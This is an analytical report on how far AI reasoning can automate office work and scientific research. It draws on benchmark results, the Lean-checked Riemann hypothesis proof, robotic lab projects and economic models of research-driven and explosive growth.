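A model that reasons better can catch more of its own mistakes, so reliability should improve with reasoning. *Fable 5.2 vs Fable 5.1* (Sobel, 2026) reports that the newer model succeeded on the first attempt at 71% of 26 difficult coding tasks, up from 53%, largely because it rarely failed mid-run any more. Outside checks also help. In a test of analysing unfamiliar software, Astra solved 88% of the problems on its first attempt and 99% within four. A programmer with good tests can pick out the right answer from several attempts, but no such test exists for choosing among four versions of a marketing plan. The model may not be a good judge either, since Hong found that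 models preferred their own work to better work by people.

Whether a model succeeds also depends partly on the task, not only on chance. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for the rest. An employer could already delegate the first group with confidence, but it is hard to know in advance which tasks belong to it.

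Vague goals are harder for models. *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work by the training-data company Surge AI, gives an example. Anna moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether she would pay less tax by selling it in October 2026 or in January 2027. The AI correctly worked out that either date would qualify for a tax break on gains of up to $250,000. But it didn't mention that she would lose the tax break if the sale was delayed past about the end of August 2027, because a seller must have lived in the property for two of the previous five years.

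The AI could have worked out the deadline with simple arithmetic from a rule it had already applied, but it lacked the habit of considering what else the client would want to know. Better reasoning might supply that habit, but it is hard to train. Developers can reward a model automatically for a correct proof, whereas somebody has to judge whether an unrequested warning was useful or annoying. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated in mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers, and cautioned that other work may not have seen the same speed-up. OpenAI says Astra is better than earlier models at asking a question when the answer could change the result, but this helps only when the model notices that something is unclear.

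Reasoning can't reveal a fact that nobody has recorded and that doesn't follow from information the model has. An experienced assistant might know that one client says "urgent" about everything, or that the finance director never reads past the first page. METR notes that real work draws on things its tasks leave out, including tacit knowledge and previous conversations. A model with good judgment could ask about such facts and infer some of them from old emails. But having the evidence is not always enough: Fable 5.1 had plenty of examples of Epoch's charts and still missed what made them good. A new employee doesn't know these things on the first day either, but learns them on the job.

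A project that lasts weeks requires memory, because it can produce far more text than fits in a language model's context window, the amount it can process at once. Developers have usually had the model summarise its earlier work when the window fills up, but each summary may leave out a detail, such as why a fix failed. OpenAI's coding software now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier sessions. Building this storage is an engineering problem that better reasoning doesn't solve, though the model does need to reason about what to write down and when to look it up.

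Models are good at finding a specific passage. When OpenAI hid eight similar passages in texts of between half a million and a million tokens, Astra scored 96% at retrieving the right one. Models do much worse when the task doesn't specify what to look for. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) introduced a test based on projects that would take weeks, each with thousands of files. At its launch in June, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3% of the tasks, and on 31 of the 91 tasks no model scored above 50%, according to The Decoder. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. Better reasoning should help here more than extra memory would.

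Reasoning seems least able to replace the ability to learn on the job. Models can now learn very efficiently within a single session. On ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar puzzles, Astra needed fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of the levels. But a model's weights stay fixed in use, so after a year in a job it has a year of notes and no more skill than it started with. Developers can release a better model, but it won't have learned from that job unless they trained it on the job's records.

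Epoch AI's tests with *Slay the Spire*, a strategy card game, suggest how much practice might matter. The models know a lot about the game from their training, and Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. At the hardest level, Astra won 17% and the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, won 20%, while top human players win about 85%. The sequel came out only this year, and at its hardest level Astra won 35% while top players won about 95%. Those players have had much more practice at making fine judgments about which card to take. But six months earlier the best models could barely win at the basic level, so new models may reach expert level before anyone works out how to make models learn from their own games.

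Mathematical ability and ability at work seem to be partly separate. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra, when it came out, had the highest score on Epoch's mathematics index but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. The gap was only three points, but if one general reasoning ability determined both scores, the same model should lead in both.

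### When is it worth delegating work to a model?

A model doesn't have to be reliable to be worth using. Suppose a report takes an employee T hours to write, checking a model's draft takes C hours, and the draft is good enough with probability p. If the employee starts again whenever the draft fails, the expected time is

C + (1 − p) × T

Using the model saves time when p is greater than C/T. If the report takes four hours and checking takes half an hour, the model needs to succeed just more than one time in eight. But if its mistakes are so subtle that checking takes three hours, it must succeed more than three times in four.

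This helps explain why programmers adopted AI agents early, since tests can find many of the agents' mistakes in minutes. It also means that a more capable model can take more work to supervise if its remaining errors are harder to see. Somebody still has to check the work, so the employee gets more done but keeps the job. To replace the employee, a firm needs a model whose work it can accept without checking, or tasks in which occasional mistakes do little harm.

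AI use is rising fast, and near-daily use has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's basic charts show how automation can proceed within a job. Epoch handed a step over to a model once the model was good enough at it, and the people who had done that step still had the rest of their work.

Even so, AI's economic impact seems to be growing more slowly than its benchmark scores. Hong and colleagues suggest this may be because a person still has to find and fix the mistakes in work that meets only two-thirds of the requirements. They expect a much larger impact as models meet all the requirements of more tasks.

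## Is reasoning enough to automate scientific research?

Like office work, most scientific research requires more than reasoning. Its most valuable products are ideas and explanations, but most sciences also depend on experiments, and somebody has to grow the cells, load the instrument or recruit the patients. How much a model without a body can speed up research in a field depends largely on how often that field has to wait for this work.

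### A country of geniuses without hands

The best-known argument that reasoning is nearly enough is *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Amodei imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. It has no body, but it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including watching video, ordering materials and giving people instructions. It can also operate existing robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and he calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This AI is multimodal and uses tools, so his argument doesn't apply to a text-only model.

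In biology, Amodei expects such a system to work like a principal investigator, the head of a laboratory who plans experiments and tells graduate students which ones to run. He argues that it could design better experiments or invent better measuring techniques, in reply to biologists who often object that AI can analyse data but can't improve it. He predicts that biology would make as much progress in 5 to 10 years as it would normally make in 50 to 100.

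He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and most of these discoveries are new tools, such as genome sequencing. He thinks a shortage of talent holds them back more than a shortage of laboratory time, because the same few people tend to make them, often in small projects that nobody expected much from. Many could also have come earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on each other, many copies of an AI could pursue them at once.

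These facts have other possible explanations. Successful scientists attract the best students and equipment, which may be why the same names recur. CRISPR's usefulness is also much easier to see in hindsight, because bacteria have many other odd features and a biologist in 1990 could not have known which would turn out to be valuable. A cleverer researcher might have made a better guess, but would still have needed a laboratory to test it.

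In "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay mainly about risks, Amodei wrote that such systems could arrive within one to two years (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), AI was by then doing 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products.

### When does more intelligence stop helping?

Amodei doesn't expect science to be completed immediately. He suggests looking at the marginal returns to intelligence, using the economists' term for the extra output from one more unit of an input when everything else stays the same. An air force with more pilots than planes, for example, gains little from another pilot. Amodei lists five things that can limit the marginal returns to intelligence.

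One limit is how long experiments take. Growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies of people can take years. Scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, so they can't run them all at once.

A lack of data can also limit research. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them build a bigger accelerator sooner, but they would still need its measurements.

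Some systems are also too complex to predict. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting each other, tiny errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Each tenfold improvement in the accuracy of the starting measurements then extends the forecast by only about 3.3 days, because log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3. Amodei therefore thinks that even a very powerful AI could predict such systems only slightly further ahead than people can.

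People impose limits too, through laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials. Finally, physics limits how fast a signal can travel and how little energy a computation can use.

Intelligence can loosen some of these limits. For example, a model might develop a cell test that replaces a slow animal experiment, or find a way to simplify trials. Amodei expects inputs other than intelligence to hold research back severely at first and less so later. He predicts that research will speed up tenfold rather than a hundredfold, mainly because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. His argument resembles Jones and Tonetti's account of weak links in the economy, but he is more hopeful that intelligence can get around them.

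### What does a medical scientist do?

Matthew Barnett, who produced the growth estimates discussed earlier, and Ege Erdil are more sceptical. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they argue that research requires much more than abstract reasoning. They judged whether each of the 14 tasks that O*NET lists for medical scientists requires only linguistic, logical or mathematical ability. They concluded that six do, including only one of the five most important.

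The first three columns below give O*NET's importance scores, shortened task descriptions, and Erdil and Barnett's judgments. The last column is a separate estimate of what a technician or robot would have to do if a model were in charge.

| Importance | Task | Reasoning alone? | Physical work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | Follow safety procedures with toxic materials | No | Nearly all of it |
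| 91 | Evaluate the effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | No | Giving doses and taking measurements |
| 87 | Plan and direct studies of disease | No | Hardly any |
| 87 | Prepare and analyse organ, tissue and cell samples | No | The preparation |
| 82 | Standardise drug doses and manufacturing procedures | Yes | Perhaps some test batches |
| 78 | Develop research methods and instruments | No | Building and trying them |
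| 78 | Teach medicine and laboratory procedures | Yes | Demonstrations at the bench |
| 77 | Study human and animal health | No | Examinations and sampling |
| 75 | Write journal articles | Yes | None |
| 75 | Write grant applications | Yes | None |
| 73 | Investigate the causes and spread of diseases | No | Collecting samples |
| 70 | Use equipment such as electron microscopes | No | Loading and maintenance |
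| 67 | Confer with health departments and industry | Yes | None |
| 60 | Advise physicians and researchers | Yes | None |

Erdil and Barnett asked whether abstract reasoning is enough for a task, not whether the task requires a body. This helps explain the surprising "no" for planning and directing studies, which Amodei's principal investigator does but which takes months of coordination. When they had GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, they used separate categories for complex computer use and physical presence, but in the list for medical scientists a "no" can mean either. A model that could manage long projects could therefore do some of the rejected tasks without a body.

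A model could take on even more tasks if it delegated the manual steps. Many electron microscopes already run from a computer, so a model could operate one after a technician had loaded the sample. A model could take charge of all but two of the 14 tasks, handling toxic materials and preparing samples, which are mostly manual work. Laboratory robots could help with repetitive jobs such as moving measured amounts of liquid, but they still handle soft material badly, which makes it hard for them to cut up an organ.

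However, even if an AI delegated the manual work, a person or machine would still have to do the physical steps in seven of the eight tasks that Erdil and Barnett rejected. A laboratory whose AI planned ten times as many studies would need roughly ten times as many samples and would soon run short of technicians.

The list is also a poor guide to how scientists spend their time. Safety procedures probably rank first because a mistake could be disastrous, not because they fill most of the day. The six approved tasks make up 43% of the list by number and 40% when weighted by importance. Neither figure measures how much faster research would go.

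Erdil and Barnett also predicted that AI would automate a large share of ordinary jobs before it could take over research. They may still be right about medicine, but AI has advanced in mathematical research before automating a large share of ordinary jobs.

### Mathematics

Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field.

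The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the formal statement was the Riemann hypothesis, that the files compiled, and that the code proved that exact statement. They also ran the proof through several independently written checkers, in case one had a bug. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

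Reasoning alone was enough to settle the question, but mathematicians also want to know why the answer is true, and understanding the proof is taking much longer than checking it. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that, according to Alpöge, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide, but its argument still rests on 13 statements it does not prove. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas to take years.

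Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas OpenAI's models have produced many results with very little guidance. In May, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* later presented ten results on long-standing problems. In October, the company posted 722 manuscripts at once. It had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them, or about 9%, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt each.

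A 9% success rate is substantial for research problems, since a mathematician who solved a few dozen in a lifetime would have had a distinguished career. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on it.

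Mathematics also shows how fast research can go when nobody has to wait for an experiment. TechSpot reported that 10,000 OpenAI agents solved one of the subject's hardest problems in 88 hours, which is about a century of continuous work for a single agent. Such work mainly requires computing power and people's time to read the results. A group of leading mathematicians that OpenAI had helped to assemble asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI refused, arguing that the tests help it develop better research tools.

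### Theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also work mostly with calculations, though their theories must eventually agree with experiments. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* reported that the best models still failed most research-level problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 50 unpublished calculations that would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, at an average cost of $2.33. Several more of its answers had seemed wrong until the experts rechecked them and found the errors in their own solutions.

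One problem required a calculation about black holes in a universe with one fewer dimension than in the original paper. The calculation took one of the paper's authors about a day. Some weaker models copied the old formulas, which don't apply in the new setting, but Astra adapted them correctly. It got 46 of the 50 problems right without internet access, so it must have learned a great deal of the physics literature during training.

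Somebody had already chosen these problems, and they called for known techniques. Chandra and colleagues point out that calculating a definite answer comes late in physics research, after someone has found a good question and put it in a form that can be calculated. In their experience, models aren't good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first is too hard, and when asked to suggest new problems, they tend to dwell on details that physicists find dull. The researchers did not measure these weaknesses, but they noted that AI working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics.

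*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) measured performance on whole research projects. Its 56 projects came from 42 physicists, who had spent an average of about 270 days on each. A model received the kind of brief a supervisor might give at the start, along with any data it needed. It then had up to ten hours to search the literature, choose a method, get results and write a paper. To pass, it had to get the right numbers and meet every requirement the project's author considered essential.

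The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 46 of 168 attempts, or 27%. It got the numbers right in about 77 attempts, but about 31 of those papers failed for some other reason. When the researchers examined Astra's 168 attempts by hand, they found nine that the marking had failed unfairly. There is no human score to compare with, and few physicists could finish such a project in ten hours.

Lack of knowledge was not the main problem. In 48% of Astra's failed attempts, its reasoning was not rigorous enough. For example, it might check a result with a method that relied on the same mistaken assumption as the result itself, so the check could never reveal the mistake. In 34%, it lacked an expert's sense of what mattered, such as which source of error would dominate an experiment. (One attempt could fail for several reasons.)

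The model's lack of a body caused none of these failures. Better reasoning should fix the circular checks. It is less clear whether better reasoning would supply the intuition about experimental errors, which physicists may acquire by spending years with equipment that goes wrong. But a model might also learn that intuition from detailed records of other people's experiments.

### Experiments that run on a computer

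AI research depends heavily on experiments, but they run in a data centre. A researcher has an idea for a better way to train a model, tries it on a small scale, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. The scarce resource is computing time, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models use it.

In their test, the model being studied decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A second model, the same one in every case, writes the code and runs it. This separates skill in choosing experiments from skill in programming. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one AI chip. The researchers recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each of eight tasks.

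They then calculated

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed ÷ hours the model needed

to reach the same score, and averaged the results. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, which means that it could match 40 hours of an expert's experiments in about 17. With only eight tasks, the estimate is uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, while one by an expert cost $9,123.

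The model was better than the experts at this kind of search, but it wasn't especially original. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final solutions and found that none contained a truly new component. The best models mostly combined published methods. But none of the experts' solutions contained a new component either, so the tasks may have given little reason to invent one.

Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. Training the same model twice can give slightly different scores by chance. The strongest experts measured this variation first, then ignored any improvement smaller than it, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

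The tasks were easier than real research in one important respect, because the researcher could get a quick, accurate score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score from Claude Opus 5, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. They tried this on only four tasks, and the fall could be due to chance, but models also do worse in office work when nobody has defined success.

Reasoning can also replace some experiments, because researchers don't need to run an experiment whose result is already clear. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models' accuracy was about halfway between that of guessing that the score would stay the same and the highest accuracy that random variation allows.

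AI research would need computing power for experiments even if researchers always chose the best ones to run. Erdil and Barnett argue that insight and experimental data probably complement each other in AI research, so if insight became abundant, researchers would eventually have to wait for more chips. Making those chips is physical work, much of it done far from any AI laboratory.

### Laboratories with robots and technicians

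Experiments on cells and chemicals require physical work as well as computation. In 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit research organisation, tested an AI system called Robin on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and suggested looking for a drug that would help certain cells in the eye clear away waste. Human researchers tested the drugs it proposed. Robin analysed their data, chose what to try next, and eventually picked out ripasudil, which doctors already used for another eye disease.

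The project took about two and a half months, from the first idea for Robin to the finished paper. Robin did the reading, planning and analysis, and people did all the bench work. The drug worked on cells in a dish, which is far from showing that it helps patients.

Robots did more of the physical work in a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published in February 2026. GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein outside living cells. Robots in Ginkgo's laboratory mixed the ingredients and measured how much protein each recipe produced, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 recipes, the protein cost 40% less to make than with the best earlier method. People still prepared the ingredients and loaded them into the machines.

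GPT-5 beat the earlier method in the third round, after about two months, so each round took about three weeks. Very little of that time can have been GPT-5's reasoning. A model that reasoned ten times faster would hardly have shortened the project, though one that chose better recipes might have needed fewer rounds.

This problem was also unusually well suited to automation. Each recipe was a list of quantities, a robot could test hundreds at once, and a single number measured success. Other laboratories have begun to connect models to equipment for materials that are harder to handle. You et al. cite a 2026 project in which a language model worked with a robotic laboratory on lithium compounds that air would spoil. But most biology still involves procedures that change from week to week, and it is cheaper to explain a new procedure to a technician than to rebuild a robot for it.

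### Which parts of research have to wait?

Reading, calculating, programming, analysing data and writing can all speed up with reasoning alone. So can the design of experiments, although people still seem better at deciding which questions deserve one. Growing cells, observing animals, following patients and building instruments have to wait. How much a whole project speeds up depends on how its time divides between the two groups:

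speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the project's time that goes on reasoning, and s is how many times faster the reasoning becomes. If reasoning becomes 100 times faster and everything else stays the same, the results are:

| Share of time spent on reasoning | Speed-up of the whole project |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 9.2 times |
| 99% | 50 times |

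Mathematics is near the bottom of this table, and long animal studies are near the top. Faster reasoning alone could make a project finish ten times sooner only if the scientist had been spending about 91% of the time reasoning, which few biologists do.

Choosing better experiments would speed up research further. Suppose a project spends half its time on reasoning and half on experiments. If a model made the reasoning almost instant, the project would go twice as fast. If the model also needed 2.3 times fewer experiments, as Opus 5.5 did in AI research, the project would go about 4.5 times as fast. Nobody has shown that models have the same advantage in biology, where experiments are noisier and rarely produce a single score.

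Amodei expects to get his tenfold acceleration mainly in a different way, by running many projects at once. With ten times as many projects, biology could make ten times as many discoveries a year, even if each project took as long as before. This answers the objection that cells grow slowly, but not Erdil and Barnett's objection, because ten times as many projects need far more laboratory space, equipment and skilled manual work. Reasoning is therefore most valuable when it finds a technique that gets more information from each experiment, as genome sequencing did.

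Clinical trials are the hardest stage to shorten. Amodei blames much of the delay on drugs that barely work, and the statistics support him. A standard rule of thumb for comparing a drug with a placebo is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A weak drug with an effect of 0.2 needs about 400 people in each group, while a strong one with an effect of 0.8 needs only about 25. If better reasoning led to stronger drugs, trials could be much smaller. Regulators also approve very effective treatments faster. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 took about nine months, and Amodei thinks two might have been enough.

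But smaller trials are not always shorter. Researchers can learn within weeks whether a vaccine produces antibodies, but they may have to follow people for years to learn whether a drug prevents dementia. Even if a drug works well, many people have to take it before rare side effects appear. Amodei hopes scientists will find reliable early signs of ageing, so that they can test drugs against it without waiting decades. A model could propose such signs from existing data, but researchers would have to follow patients to confirm that the signs predict how long people stay healthy.

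## Would automating research add more growth than automating ordinary work?

Based on past figures, automating ordinary work would add more growth in total, because far more money goes to it than to research. Automating research could still add more if AI used it to improve AI, since each improvement would help produce the next. A model without a body could do much of this research. Economists disagree about whether progress would keep speeding up or would soon be limited by the supply of chips, laboratories and robots.

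### What research has contributed so far

In their article for Epoch AI, Erdil and Barnett note that US labor productivity, or output per hour of work, grew about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Total factor productivity accounted for 0.8 points of this, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.2 points to research paid for by private firms. Erdil and Barnett double that figure to include public research, which is a quarter of the total but whose benefits seem to spread more widely. Research then explains 0.4 points a year, or about 20% of the growth in labor productivity. About half of the growth came from giving each worker more machines and other capital, and much of the rest came from sources like better management and learning by doing.

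They also point out that the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. By their estimate, 1% more labor raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times the effect of 1% more research. They conclude that automating whatever the economy already pays the most for would produce the most value. They still expect that automating all research and nothing else would add at least a few percentage points to yearly growth.

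However, the same figures suggest that research is the better use for the first AI workers. If 1% more ordinary labor costs 20 times as much as 1% more research labor but adds only five times as much output, a dollar spent on research adds about four times as much output as a dollar spent on ordinary labor. This estimate is rough, because research also needs equipment and can take decades to raise output. The advantage would also shrink as more AI workers moved into research and began to duplicate each other's efforts. Firms may still not put AI workers into research first. Erdil and Barnett note that most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the company that paid for it, so AI developers may earn more by selling to ordinary businesses.

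The 20% figure is probably also too low, since firms buy more machines partly because research produces machines worth buying. In the model by Korinek and colleagues, each point of TFP growth eventually adds 1/0.6 = 1.67 points to growth in output per worker, once firms have invested in response. Counted this way, research's 0.4 points become 0.67, or 35% of the total, which is still less than half.

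GDP also leaves out some of what research produces. A cure for a common cancer could give millions of people extra years of life, though sales of the drug might hardly affect national output. And past growth came from a research workforce that grew slowly and couldn't redesign itself, so we can infer little from it about what millions of AI researchers could do.

### How AI could improve AI

If AI systems took over AI research, they could find a more efficient algorithm, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who could then find the next improvement. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains that whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the number of times the technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is 1, each doubling of the technology takes as long as the one before. If r is above 1, each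 doubling takes less time than the last, and if it is below 1, each takes longer.

For example, suppose r is 1.2 and AI software takes 12 months to double in efficiency. Each further doubling then takes about 11% less time than the last, so the second takes 10.7 months and the third 9.5. Infinitely many doublings would take about nine years in total, which economists call a singularity. This can't actually happen, because r would fall below 1 as the technology approached its physical limits, but a great deal of progress could come first. If r were 0.8, each doubling would take 19% longer than the last.

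The value of r for AI software is very uncertain. Forethought cites estimates of 1.4 for the efficiency of training image classifiers and 0.8 for chess programs. An estimate that also counts new abilities and allows for limited computing power is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought puts the chance that software research alone would keep accelerating at about 50%.

Forethought considers two other feedback loops more promising. In the first, AI designs better chips, which run more AI. Forethought gives this loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself. In the second, which it gives an 80% chance, AI and robots build more chips. Designing chips is mostly thinking, but building them requires machines that can do physical work. These odds are rough guesses and don't account for anything people might do to slow the process, such as regulation.

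### The condition for explosive growth

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine loops like these in one mathematical model. Progress in one field of research speeds up research in the others, and a richer economy pays for more research. They prove that if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate keeps rising.

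A simplified version of their condition, which reproduces the thresholds they report, is

r₁s + r₂c + me > 1

Here s is the share of software research tasks that AI does, c is its share of chip research, and e is its share of all other work, including other research. The strength of the software loop is r₁ and that of the chip loop is r₂. Forethought's estimates, before adjustments, are about 1 and 5. The last number, m, measures the loop through the rest of the economy:

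m = 1 + r₃/0.6

The 1 is there because AI that does ordinary work increases output, which pays for more computers. r₃ is the value of r for research in general. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues found that research effort must rise by about 3.1% for each 1% rise in productivity to keep growth steady, so r₃ is 1/3.1, or 0.32. Dividing r₃ by labor's share of income, 0.6, allows for the investment that follows. Adding the 1 makes m about 1.54.

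To see why the threshold is 1, suppose the supply of AI labor rises by 1%. The left-hand side is the further percentage rise that this extra labor causes. If that is more than 1%, each round of improvement is bigger than the last.

| What AI automates | Left-hand side |
|---|---|
| About 13% of tasks in every sector | 0.133 × (1 + 5 + 1.54) = 1.0 |
| 20% of chip research and nothing else | 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 |
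| All software research and nothing else | 1 × 1 = 1.0 |
| All software research and 5% of everything else | 1 + 0.25 + 0.08 = 1.33 |

Fully automating software research only just reaches the threshold for explosive growth, so a slightly lower r would prevent the explosion. But in a simulation by Davidson and colleagues where just 5% of the other work is automated as well, a singularity arrives within six years.

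None of these cases obviously requires a body, so in this model an AI without one could still set off explosive growth. AI researchers work on computers, and Forethought assumes that cognitive labor makes up 60% of the inputs to chip research, three times the 20% needed. Barnett's estimate that 34% of all tasks are remote is also well above the 13% needed.

The result depends on an assumption about how easily tasks can replace each other. The simplified condition sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 1, so the tasks AI does can make up for the tasks it can't do. If AI did 20% of the tasks in chip research and became 1,000 times more plentiful, total research effort would rise about fourfold (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4), and it could keep rising with more AI. At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited AI labor would raise research effort by only 25% (1/0.8 = 1.25), because people would still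 have to do the other 80% of the tasks.

The choice of elasticity also matters for science in general. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats research as a mixture of cognitive and physical inputs with an elasticity of 1, and gives the cognitive part a weight of 0.7 because labor is about 70% of US research spending. With 1,000 times as much cognitive labor and the same laboratories, research effort would rise 126-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would rise only 3.3-fold.

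Davidson and colleagues report that their result still holds despite such bottlenecks if AI keeps taking over the tasks that hold research back fast enough. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this in AI research by assuming that each 1% improvement in the technology shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. If μ were 0.5, doubling the technology would cut that share from, say, 20% to 14%.

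In software research, the share of tasks left to humans could in principle fall to zero. In chip research, a model without a body would get stuck once only physical tasks were left, such as running test wafers through a factory and repairing the equipment. A better chip design also helps only once somebody manufactures it. So a model without a body might cross the threshold but be unable to sustain explosive growth.

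### Why does another model find almost no effect?

Anton Korinek, who co-wrote that paper, also led the work on economic scenarios to 2030, in which faster research hardly matters. Even in the extreme scenario, the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030 than it would be without AI.

Korinek and colleagues assume that AI doesn't change the share of GDP spent on research. In the extreme scenario GDP is 32% higher by 2030, so research input is also 32% higher, or 0.28 on a logarithmic scale. Because ideas get harder to find, they divide this by 2.86 to get the long-run effect on the stock of ideas, which is about 10%. That increase takes decades to accumulate. By 2030 the stock is growing at 2.02% a year instead of 1.67%, but it is not yet much larger than it would otherwise have been.

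Four assumptions account for most of the difference between the two papers:

| | Davidson and colleagues | Korinek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Does research make AI better? | Yes, and better AI does more research | No, each scenario fixes AI's progress in advance |
| How fast do ideas get harder to find? | Slowly for chips, faster for software and fastest elsewhere | At one fairly fast rate for the whole economy |
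| How easily can tasks replace each other? | Easily in the simple case (elasticity of 1) | With difficulty (elasticity of 0.5) |
| How long does growth have to build up? | Until it explodes | Until 2030 |

The missing feedback matters most. Korinek and colleagues say that their model can't produce the explosion in the other paper, so its effects on innovation are probably a lower bound. They count any benefit from AI improving itself as part of the progress that each scenario assumes. Their 0.6% therefore isn't a forecast that automated AI research will achieve little.

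The outcome also depends heavily on how fast ideas get harder to find. If software and chips were as hard to improve as the economy in general, with r at 0.32 for both, automating all the research in both fields would bring the left-hand side of the condition to only 0.65. AI would also have to do about 23% of the other work in the economy to cross the threshold. Automating research alone can therefore set off an explosion only if these two fields are unusually easy to improve. Chips have been so far, but Forethought notes that experts think current manufacturing methods are nearing their physical limits.

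### Does AI research have to wait for chips?

AI research relies on experiments, so a shortage of computing power could hold it back no matter how many AI researchers there were. Erdil and Barnett consider this the main weakness in the case for a software loop. If research needed only effort, they would put the chance of a software singularity at about 50%. But computing power for experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter a great deal.

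They find no good estimate of how easily insight can replace experiments, so they borrow one from US manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that, at this value, a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. For example, if researchers and computing power began with equal weight, unlimited researchers would raise total research effort only about fivefold without more chips.

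Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company spends its research budget efficiently, then

computing power per researcher = constant × (researcher's wage / price of computing)^σ

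Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity, σ, at 2.58, which means that when computing became half as expensive relative to wages, companies used about six times as much of it per researcher. At that elasticity, a shortage of chips would not stop the software loop, and whether the loop exploded would depend on r.

But Whitfill and Wu worried that total computing power was the wrong measure, because as AI models grow, researchers need bigger experiments to learn anything useful about them, and bigger experiments use more computing power. They therefore estimated σ again using the number of experiments near the size of the leading models. The result was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

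Neither estimate is reliable. Both come from only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no proper figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. They admit the result "could be badly wrong".

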